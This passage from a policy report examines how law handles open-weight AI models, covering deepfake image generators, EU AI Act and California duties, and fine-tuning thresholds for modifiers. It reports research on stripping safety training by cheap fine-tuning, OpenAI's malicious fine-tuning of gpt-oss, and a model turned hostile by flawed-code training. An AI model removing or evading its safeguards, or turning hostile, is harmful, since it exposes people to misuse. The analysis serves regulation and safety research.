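The count includes variants that people may never have used for sexual images. Hawkins and colleagues also examined about 2,080 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, that depicted identifiable people. Of these variants, 96% depicted women. The researchers classed 257, or about one in eight, as openly sexual, mostly because the subjects were performers in adult films. The true share is probably higher, since Civitai's ban on suggestive pictures of real people gave creators a reason to hide what a variant was for.

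The study found no variants made to produce photorealistic images of children, but Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making child sexual abuse material.

Many of the creators were individuals. One user had uploaded 975 variants, but about half of the 2,804 creators had uploaded only one. No regulator could inspect them all, so the hosting site was the easiest place to intervene. In May 2025, Civitai committed to removing every variant in the study, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025). Removal from the site does not affect copies people already have.

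### Offences that apply whatever the size

Governments have responded with bans that have no compute or revenue threshold:

| Law | What it forbids | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|
| UK offence on child abuse image generators | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator made for child sexual abuse material | Too new for a useful record; up to five years in prison |
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing intimate images of real people without consent, including AI-made ones | Criminal offence since May 2025, with a first conviction in April 2026; removal duty for websites since May 2026 |
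| EU ban, added to the AI Act | Supplying or using AI systems to make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None yet; applies from 2 December 2026 |

The UK offence covers the tool itself, so the police can act before anyone makes a picture with it. It can apply to a person who keeps such a generator on a laptop as well as to a company that sells one. It concerns only images of children, but a separate offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers people who create sexual images of adults without consent, or ask someone else to.

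The Take It Down Act covers publication and requires websites that host users' content to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission can act against websites that don't. The first person convicted under the act, an Ohio man, pleaded guilty to publishing AI-made images. But the act does not prohibit building or sharing the generator, so uploading the 34,439 variants in the Oxford study would not by itself have broken it, even if it had been in force throughout the study.

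For companies, the EU's ban goes further than either. It covers systems made for this purpose and systems that suppliers put on the market without reasonable safeguards against it, so it can apply to an ordinary image generator as well as a "nudify" app. Fines for prohibited practices under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and the maximum for smaller companies is the lower of the two. Neither smaller companies nor open-source systems are exempt from the ban.

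EU law may be harder to apply to individuals. The AI Act does not regulate private, non-professional use, so the ban on using these systems would not apply to someone making images at home for himself, although national criminal law might. The Act also distinguishes an AI system from a model, which is one component of a system. A LoRA file works only when loaded into an image generator, and it is not yet clear whether uploading one counts as supplying a system.

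A strict ban on tools can also hinder safety work. Testing whether a model will produce child abuse images could be a crime, because the tester might create one. The UK government therefore proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection groups run such tests.

### Would the same approach work for biology?

The UK can ban child abuse image generators outright because, unlike biological tools, they have no legitimate use. A tool that predicts which mutations might help a virus escape immunity can help someone design a worse virus, but it can also help a vaccine maker prepare for the next variant. Banning such tools would stop both uses. A ban limited to tools made for building weapons would miss almost all tools that can make this prediction, because their developers made them for medicine or basic research.

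Many countries already make it a crime to develop a biological weapon, and these laws apply to lone researchers as well as companies. They do not require the developer of a design tool to test it or restrict access before releasing it. Prosecution also comes too late if a weapon has already started an epidemic.

Purpose can be hard to prove for image generators too. Only one in eight of the variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined was openly sexual. For the rest, a prosecutor might need evidence from messages, training photographs or the images people made. The EU avoids part of this difficulty by asking whether the supplier took reasonable precautions rather than what it intended.

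A similar duty for biological tools would reach small developers without banning their work, but it would need safeguards that are hard to undo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the science comparatively mature for image abuse, but still lists safeguards that survive fine-tuning of openly released models as a research priority. Biological tools have the same weakness. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data, but its weights are public, so someone with the skill and the data could train it on those viruses later.

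## Who is responsible for an open-weight model after release?

A developer that publishes an open-weight model keeps its legal duties after release but loses most of the means to carry them out. It cannot take back copies, see how people use them or fix them. The site that hosts the download has few duties. The decision to publish is therefore the last point at which anyone can reliably control the model. Below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, the AI laws described so far do not require the developer to check for catastrophic risks before publishing.

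OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a good example of how these rules apply. OpenAI published the model's weights on 5 August 2025, three days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. Before the release, it ran an unusually thorough test of what a hostile user could do with the model.

### What did OpenAI owe before release?

The answer depends on training compute. OpenAI reported that training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, and the European Commission accepts estimates based on chip use. An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, which gives:

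(2.1 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Training runs don't reach the hardware's peak speed, so the model's training compute is very probably below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It is well above 10^23 FLOP, so the EU treats the model as an ordinary general-purpose model.

The AI Act lifts some duties from ordinary models with a free and open-source licence. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what remains:

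| Duty | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Lifted | Applies |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Lifted | Applies |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is elsewhere | Lifted | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |
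| Risk assessment, testing, incident reports, cybersecurity | Never applied | Applies |

The AI Act's recitals justify the exemption on the grounds that open models are valuable to research and business and already provide transparency. Anyone can inspect published weights, so there is less need for documentation describing them. But the weights reveal little about the training data, so providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a data summary. It also takes testing to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so openness does not replace the systemic-risk duties.

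The exemption also ends if the Commission designates a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk. For an open-weight model, this could easily come too late, because the new duties start only when the Commission informs the developer, and by then people may have made thousands of copies. The Commission can find out earlier about models above 10^25, because their developers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen before training has finished.

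California's SB 53 was not yet in force when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Even if it had been, it would not have required a transparency report or a risk assessment for the model, because training it took less than a thirteenth of the act's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The act has no exemption for open weights, so OpenAI would have to produce the same framework and risk assessments for an open-weight model above the threshold as for a closed one.

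### Which licences qualify?

A licence qualifies for the EU exemption only if it lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows all of this. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta chose the same licence for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for personal computers that it released in August 2026.

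The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research or other non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or demand a further licence once a product has a certain number of users. Meta's licence for its earlier Llama 4 models set that number at 700 million monthly users. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed, and whether the Commission would accept it would depend on its terms.

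Developers may still earn money from an open model in limited ways. They may sell optional support, but they may not charge businesses for the model while letting academics use it free, or offer it only on their own website alongside paid advertisements. The Commission disregards payments between microenterprises, which are firms with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover.

A licence may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't unfairly target particular groups. A developer can therefore ban weapons work without losing the exemption. The ban gives the developer grounds to sue a company that breaks the terms, but will do little to deter someone planning an attack.

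### What counts as release?

In the EU, a developer's duties begin when it places a model on the market, which means first supplying it there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. Uploading weights to a public repository for download in the EU is enough. A hobbyist who shares a model for fun could argue that the duties do not apply because the activity is not commercial, but the Commission decides such questions case by case.

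The developer that uploads a model is its provider, rather than the repository that hosts it. When OpenAI put gpt-oss on Hugging Face, the legal duties stayed with OpenAI. If OpenAI later trains the model further and publishes an update, the Commission treats both versions as one model with one continuing set of duties.

In California's rules, "deploy" covers making a frontier model available to a third party to use, modify or copy, which clearly includes publishing its weights. It does not cover giving the weights to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation, so a developer can have a model tested before it has to publish a report.

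### What can the developer still do afterwards?

In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for every user. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could remove its own download page, but it has no reliable way to stop people using or sharing the copies they already have.

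A closed model's developer can also monitor for suspicious requests, block them with separate filtering software and ban the user. AISI points out that these measures depend on controlling access to the model, so the developer permanently loses them once it releases the weights. A company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers can add its own monitoring, but customers can avoid it by running a copy elsewhere.

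The EU duties that continue for gpt-oss are the copyright policy and the summary of training data, and neither has much to do with misuse. The provider of an open model with systemic risk must keep assessing and reducing its risks for as long as the model is in use, and it can still usefully carry out part of that duty after release. Because the provider still has a copy, it can test the model again when someone invents a better method of fine-tuning or a new tool for the model to use. If it finds a danger, it can warn governments and the companies whose software is exposed, and hold back its next release.

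Incident reporting works less well for open-weight models after release because the developer no longer sees how people use the model and will mostly learn of harm from the police, researchers or the press. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that rarely learns of incidents may have few to report. Protecting the weights from theft serves no purpose once they are public.

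Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand that a provider recall a general-purpose model from the EU market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall could close the official download page and persuade law-abiding companies to stop using the model, but criminals would keep their copies.

### Developers outside the EU

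The AI Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A Chinese company that uploads weights to an international repository without excluding the EU is therefore a provider under the Act. But if the model qualifies as open-source and has no systemic risk, the company does not need a representative in the EU, so regulators may have nobody local to contact.

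A developer can avoid becoming the model's provider under EU rules by clearly excluding the EU. If another company then builds the model into a system and sells it there, the European Commission treats that company as the provider of both the model and the system. Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai publishes weights on terms that forbid any use in the EU, including inside other companies' products, and a Spanish company builds them into a customer-service system that it sells in Madrid. The Spanish company must then publish a summary of the training data, which it may know nothing about. It probably can't claim the open-source exemption, because a licence that excludes a whole region does not let everyone use the model.

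Excluding the EU only partly may not shift the provider's duties to someone else. Llama 4's terms barred people and companies in the EU from using its multimodal models directly, but let them use other companies' products that contained the models. The Commission requires the exclusion to cover such products, so Meta would probably remain the provider. When someone in the EU downloads a forbidden copy for private use, no one becomes a new provider.

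European regulators have limited leverage over Chinese laboratories. The maximum fine for Z.ai would be €15 million, more than a tenth of its 2025 revenue, but the threat matters only if the company has assets or wants customers in Europe. Regulators can more easily enforce rules against European businesses that build on a Chinese model, or block a service that the laboratory runs. Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, but people could still download the weights.

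Meta argues that American restrictions make this problem worse. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg published an essay alongside the release of Muse Glimmer, saying that US "restrictions" benefit "foreign labs". He has a point about rules that bind only American companies, since users could switch to a Chinese model of similar ability. But Meta also has a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that the company promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a more powerful model, within weeks.

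### What must hosting sites do?

Hosting sites do not have to test the models people upload or check that the developers have met their duties under the AI Act. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to accept and deal with reports of illegal content, but a general-purpose model that could help with hacking is usually legal. Laws against particular tools, such as the UK's ban on generators of child abuse images, give hosts a much stronger reason to act.

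Most of what hosts do beyond this is voluntary, such as Civitai's promise to remove celebrity image models. Hugging Face lets developers require users to accept conditions before downloading a model, and the Commission allows reasonable identity checks under the open-source exemption. But Hugging Face also helps models spread. By the day Meta released Muse Glimmer, Hugging Face had added support for it to several popular software libraries.

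Stricter hosts would have plenty to remove. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, many of which are easy to find by searching Hugging Face for "uncensored". Some have innocent uses, such as writing violent fiction or testing security software. An author at the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, proposes extending legal obligations to companies that run models for others. Unlike download sites, these companies can see the requests users send to the models, but attackers could still run the models on their own machines.

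### How dangerous could a hostile user make gpt-oss?

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible before releasing it. The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods to simulate an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on compute, but could not train such a model from scratch. They called this process malicious fine-tuning.

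They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained one version to use a web browser and solve biology problems, including finding errors that another model had planted in laboratory procedures. They trained another version on 264 hacking challenges.

The comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model is rated High if it could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

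| | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin |
| SecureBio's four outside biology tests | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Hacking | Lower or equal on every test | Not compared |

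Fine-tuning hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. The fine-tuned model solved slightly more professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate on the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would be risky against a live system, whose owner could notice them.

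OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). This was real evidence in favour of release, but it was also the developer's judgement of its own product. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was small, that it included no undiscovered flaws in real software, and that better tools might have helped the model. They also did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

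METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR's table lists eight as implemented, and METR considers one more, a request for clear criteria for calling a model High, partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them, so outsiders cannot check how close gpt-oss came to them.

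The review had tight limits. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change. The test also did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI assumed. In METR's example, a biology start-up heavily retrains the model for its own work, without necessarily intending harm, and publishes the result, which others then misuse.

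#### Did 2026 releases get the same scrutiny?

The government tests of the leading Chinese releases in 2026 were narrower. Z.ai made GLM-5.2 available for download on 16 June, and CAISI completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. CAISI tested whether cleverly worded prompts could defeat the model's safeguards, but not whether the safeguards could withstand fine-tuning. It notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist prompts.

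Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, which allowed some testing before the weights came out. Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release because a developer can still change its plans if a test goes badly. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July. The safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting cyberattacks, but the institutes had no power to delay the release. They did not report trying to make the model more dangerous by fine-tuning it.

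Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an independent evaluation in which researchers affiliated with Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program and Brown University fine-tuned Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5. They submitted the evaluation in April 2026, more than two months after the model's release. Nexairi puts the compute cost of the fine-tuning at under $500. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had thousands of times as much to spend, which suggests that removing safeguards is much cheaper than trying to add new abilities.

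### Can safeguards survive modification?

Casper and colleagues report that no current safeguard can withstand enough fine-tuning. The realistic aim is to make harmful changes slow and expensive. A November 2025 table by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, lists seven large developers that had published weights, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. None had added safeguards designed to resist tampering.

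The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place, and an attacker only has to undo that training. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, filtering took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. In other experiments, filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats.

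OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, even though it filtered hazardous biology from the training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. With refusals trained away, the two models did about equally well on biology tests. Filtering may need to remove most of a field to work, which would make the model less useful to honest biologists. It looks even less suitable for preventing hacking, because defenders need to understand the same flaws that attackers exploit.

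### Should the test be how much danger a release adds?

Open models have large benefits, and a rule that delays their release also delays those benefits. AISI notes that a user can run an open model privately without sending any data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task and rely on it not to change or disappear. A hospital could use one on patient records that it may not send to an outside company. Researchers can also examine the model's internals, and DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

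Because of these benefits, two influential 2024 publications focused on how much danger a release adds to what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, called this marginal risk. It proposed comparing an open model with closed models and existing technology such as search engines, and taking account of existing defences. Most earlier studies of misuse, it found, had not made this comparison. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same idea in a report that July. It advised against restricting open weights at that time and recommended that the government monitor the evidence in case restrictions became necessary.

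OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss. On most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released version, so withholding it would have denied attackers little. The comparison was conservative, because Wallace and colleagues gave the full hostile fine-tuning only to their own model and so underestimated what the others could do. This is a strong argument for a single release that resembles models already in circulation.

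It works badly as the only rule for a long series of releases. Suppose each new model raises the best open-weight score on a test of dangerous knowledge by d points above a starting score S₀. After n releases the score is:

S = S₀ + n × d

If regulators object only when a release raises the score by more than 5 points, ten releases that each add 2 points will raise it by 20 without an objection. The least careful developer also sets the standard for everyone else, because each model it publishes makes the next model look less harmful by comparison.

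In August 2025, OpenAI could point out that gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3. Open models have since matched o3 on Epoch AI's general index, so a developer releasing a similar model today could say it adds little to what open models can already do.

Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk. In practice, a developer would set a level of risk above which it would not publish weights, even if a rival already had. OpenAI's High threshold could serve as such a limit, but outsiders could hold the company to it only if OpenAI published which test results would count as High.

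## When do rules reach those who modify or run another company's model?

Rules on advanced AI seldom cover companies that modify another company's model, and even less often cover those that only run one. The EU generally treats a modifier as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. California's SB 53 may cover a modifier only if it uses more than 10^26 operations of its own, depending on how one reads a definition. Yet a modifier can remove a model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars. A company that runs a model can also cause harm without training anything, as a testing contractor's work for three large developers showed in 2026.

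### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act does not settle who answers for a modified model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that it also leaves open what kind of change creates a new model, so the European Commission addressed both questions in its July 2025 guidelines. A modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, the guidelines use compute:

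C_mod > C_orig ÷ 3

C_mod is the compute used for the modification and C_orig is the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier keeps the model the same size and trains all of it, both sides contain the same 6 × N from the usual formula, which cancels out:

D_mod > D_orig ÷ 3

The modifier must therefore train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. Suppose the original model has 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

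6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, which is a lot of text for a specialised product, uses only this much:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

The fine-tuning takes one fifty-thousandth of the compute needed to reach the threshold. At the 2024 chip prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, the fine-tuning would cost about $30, and reaching the threshold would cost about $1.5 million.

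The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, the 2025 draft set a fixed threshold of roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP. In the example, training on about 7 billion tokens would have been enough to cross it.

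#### When the original compute is secret

A modifier often cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used. The guidelines then substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold:

| Original model | Line if its compute is known | Line if its compute is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, no systemic risk | A third of the actual figure | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Systemic risk | A third of the actual figure | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

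These substitutes are low for the class of models they apply to. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model had kept its training data secret, a modifier would cross the threshold after training on about 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. The developer's secrecy would make the rule stricter for its customers, though the fine-tuning in the example would still be far below the threshold.

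#### What a modifier must do above the line

A modifier of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes. Its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

The duties are much heavier if the original model was classed as posing systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full systemic-risk duties. The guidelines justify this on the grounds that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

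Few modifiers will have any of these duties soon. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking". It also presents this as an advantage in its FAQ, because the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without the burden of provider duties.

The rule leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If another company trained it further with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the total would be about 1.02 × 10^25, over the 10^25 threshold. But the company would have added only about 5% of the original compute, so the one-third indicator would not make it a provider. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe a provision in the draft that would have covered a modifier whose work first took the combined total past 10^25, but the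 final section on modifiers has no such provision. The Commission could still argue that the model had changed significantly, but without a numerical criterion to support the argument.

#### Did the rule change in 2026?

The one-third rule appears to be unchanged, since the Commission's FAQ still included it in April 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of compute thresholds among the year's priorities, but a review does not itself change the thresholds. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the guidelines' publication date as 18 July 2026, probably by mistake, since the Commission published them on 18 July 2025.

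Enforcement did change in August, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, intends to start with technical discussions and use formal powers if those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

Modifiers still face some uncertainty about dates. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, ask what happens when someone substantially modifies a model released before August 2025. The original provider has until August 2027 to comply, so the modifier may need information that the provider is not yet required to prepare.

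### California's two approaches

SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold for fine-tuning models that someone else had trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A company that fine-tuned one of these models would have taken on a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Below that threshold, the original developer would have remained responsible for taking reasonable care that neither its own versions nor modified ones posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

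SB 53 sets no separate threshold for those who modify a model and does not make original developers responsible for other people's modifications. It counts the computing used for fine-tuning and other material changes to a "preceding foundation model" towards the 10^26 operations that make a model a frontier model. The act does not specify whether the preceding model has to be the developer's own, so this provision could cover changes to another company's model or only changes to the developer's own.

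On the first reading, the base model's compute counts toward the fine-tuner's total. A company that lightly fine-tuned an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would therefore be treated as having trained a frontier model. A start-up would fall in the act's lighter tier, while a bank with over $500 million in revenue would fall in the upper tier and need a safety framework.

On the second reading, only the fine-tuner's own compute counts. This reading is more likely, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the person has used or intends to use, and because the legislature said it aimed not to burden smaller companies behind the frontier. But it would let two unrelated companies split the work. If one trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and the other continued training it with the same amount, the finished model would have taken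 1.8 × 10^26 operations, and neither company would be a frontier developer.

New York and Illinois copied California's definitions, so the same question arises there. The table shows how much compute a modifier could use before each rule applied to it:

| Rule | Original model: 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Original model: 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU, one-third rule | 2.1 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 |
| SB 1047, vetoed | No fine-tuning line | 3 × 10^25, plus $10 million |
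| SB 53, compute inherited | About 9.4 × 10^25 | Any amount |
| SB 53, own compute only | 10^26 | 10^26 |

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a threshold of 15% of the original training compute, which is lower than the Commission's and close to the 14.4% at which they estimated a small gain in general ability. In the 70-billion-parameter example, this would reduce the threshold from 5 trillion tokens to 2.25 trillion, still 22,500 times the company's fine-tuning data. A 15% threshold would also miss some large gains in narrow skills, which can take less than 10% of the original compute.

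### What can a cheap modification do?

Removing a model's safeguards costs very little. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 while keeping its general abilities. Qi and colleagues reported the same year doing this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, for less than 20 cents through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

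Newer models have proved vulnerable too. According to the 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a far larger model, fine-tuning it cost less than $500 in compute. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues found in 2025 that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would help with weapons and cyberattacks after fine-tuning through the companies' own services.

Companies can also weaken safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data made models more willing to comply with dangerous requests, though less so than deliberate attacks did. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave almost none. Most companies would not choose such training data, but one that trained a model on its own old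 software without checking it might include some. Hacker and Holweg cite this kind of effect when they reject the assumption that a small modification poses a small risk.

Adding a new ability is sometimes cheap as well. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Training took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Even at peak speed, they could have performed only this many operations:

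16 × (26 × 60) × (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP

The original model took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train, so the modification used less than 1/40,000 of the EU's threshold. Part of the improvement came from letting the model reason for longer, and the original model had already learned a great deal of mathematics. Hacking ability was harder to improve in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, where fine-tuning by a well-resourced team made little difference. How hard it is to add an ability therefore depends heavily on what the original model can already do.

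The one-third threshold can still indicate whether a company has in effect built a new model, since a company that has trained a model on trillions of tokens probably knows more about the result than the original developer does. But it is almost useless for judging whether a modifier has made a model more dangerous, because removing safeguards takes so little compute. A threshold low enough to cover the removal of safeguards would also cover most businesses that adapt a model to their own documents.

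### Who should manage the risk?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways governments could address the risks of modified models. They could regulate modifiers directly, make original developers limit the risks of modification, or rely on liability law and voluntary guidance. The paper defines modifiers broadly enough to include people who build software around a model, whom most laws treat as operators.

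#### Regulating modifiers

A modifier knows what it changed and is often the only party that can test the finished product. A regulator could require it to look for new dangerous capabilities and to report incidents. But modifiers range from individuals to large corporations in many countries, and Williams and colleagues doubt that one set of duties could suit them all. Some also know too little about the original model to test it well.

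They would therefore limit any duties to modifiers likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. To identify these modifiers, Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third rule but add a short, structured assessment of what could go wrong. A modifier that found a major new risk would become a provider even if it had used very little compute. For example, a company could fine-tune a model on well-curated industrial data without taking on provider duties, but one that trained a model on hate speech could not.

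This would work better than a compute threshold alone for businesses that act in good faith. But it relies on modifiers to assess themselves, and someone who removes safeguards to misuse a model has no reason to do so. A regulator might also struggle to find out about the modification. The most likely benefit is that a careless start-up would discover a problem before releasing its product.

#### Making original developers limit the risk

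Williams and colleagues expect rules on original developers to be necessary. These developers usually have more money and expertise than those who modify their models, and there are fewer of them to supervise. A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service can screen training data, test the modified model and refuse dangerous requests. The Commission's guidelines suggest that who controls the weights may help determine who counts as having modified such a model, so the developer may already bear part of the responsibility.

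The approach works less well for open-weight models. Their developers can test what a hostile user might do before release, as OpenAI did, but they can't supervise modifications afterwards. SB 1047 would still have made the largest developers take reasonable care over modified versions. That would have given them a strong reason to test for tampering, but critics feared it would also discourage them from publishing weights. Williams and colleagues recognise a similar danger, that developers will restrict useful modifications to protect themselves.

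This option is also limited by the thresholds. If the law places duties only on developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, it doesn't cover modified versions of DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2.5, whose original training used far fewer.

#### Liability and guidance

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue voluntary guidance now, whatever else they do. This guidance costs little and could help companies that weaken safeguards without realising it. Courts could also make those who modify models pay for harm they cause, and governments could clarify how existing law applies to them.

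The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes its manufacturer under the directive and can be liable for defects. This liability applies to companies of any size, so it is broader than the rules on frontier developers.

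Liability works best when the person responsible can be found and can pay. An established company would have insurance and assets to protect. A three-person start-up could not compensate the victims of a major cyberattack, and an anonymous modifier might never appear in court. Victims would also have to show that the modified model caused the harm, which could be difficult if the attacker used several tools.

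The second option helps most with closed models, because their developers keep control of them. For open-weight models, much of the protection would have to come from testing before release, with duties on modifiers whose products carry unusual risks. Williams and colleagues similarly would start with measures aimed at original developers and be ready to regulate some modifiers if those measures left too much risk.

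### What about operators?

A company that uses a model without changing its parameters almost never becomes the model's provider in the EU. Endal and colleagues describe two companies that concluded they were not providers of general-purpose models. One, an IT company, built customised chatbots on GPT-4 by writing instructions and connecting the model to customers' documents, then sold the chatbots under its own name. The other, a Swiss firm called Unique AI, did something similar for banks and insurers, using agents that can carry out multi-step tasks, and based its conclusion on a legal opinion.

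The Act does regulate some operators based on how they use a model. Hacker and Holweg argue that a personnel department that uses ChatGPT to screen job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if staff check the results. The duties for such systems will apply from December 2027. High-risk uses include recruitment and policing, but there is no general category for letting an agent test or attack computer networks.

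Operators can add risk without using any training compute. Hacker and Holweg consider a chatbot that can search documents. Connecting it to an ordinary company archive usually creates no major new risk, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files might. A compute threshold can't distinguish the two cases, because both use the same unmodified model.

California's SB 53 places no duties on companies merely for operating a model. A company that runs a large developer's frontier model does not share that developer's duty to assess catastrophic risks, even if it has removed restrictions or given the model internet access.

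### The tests at Irregular

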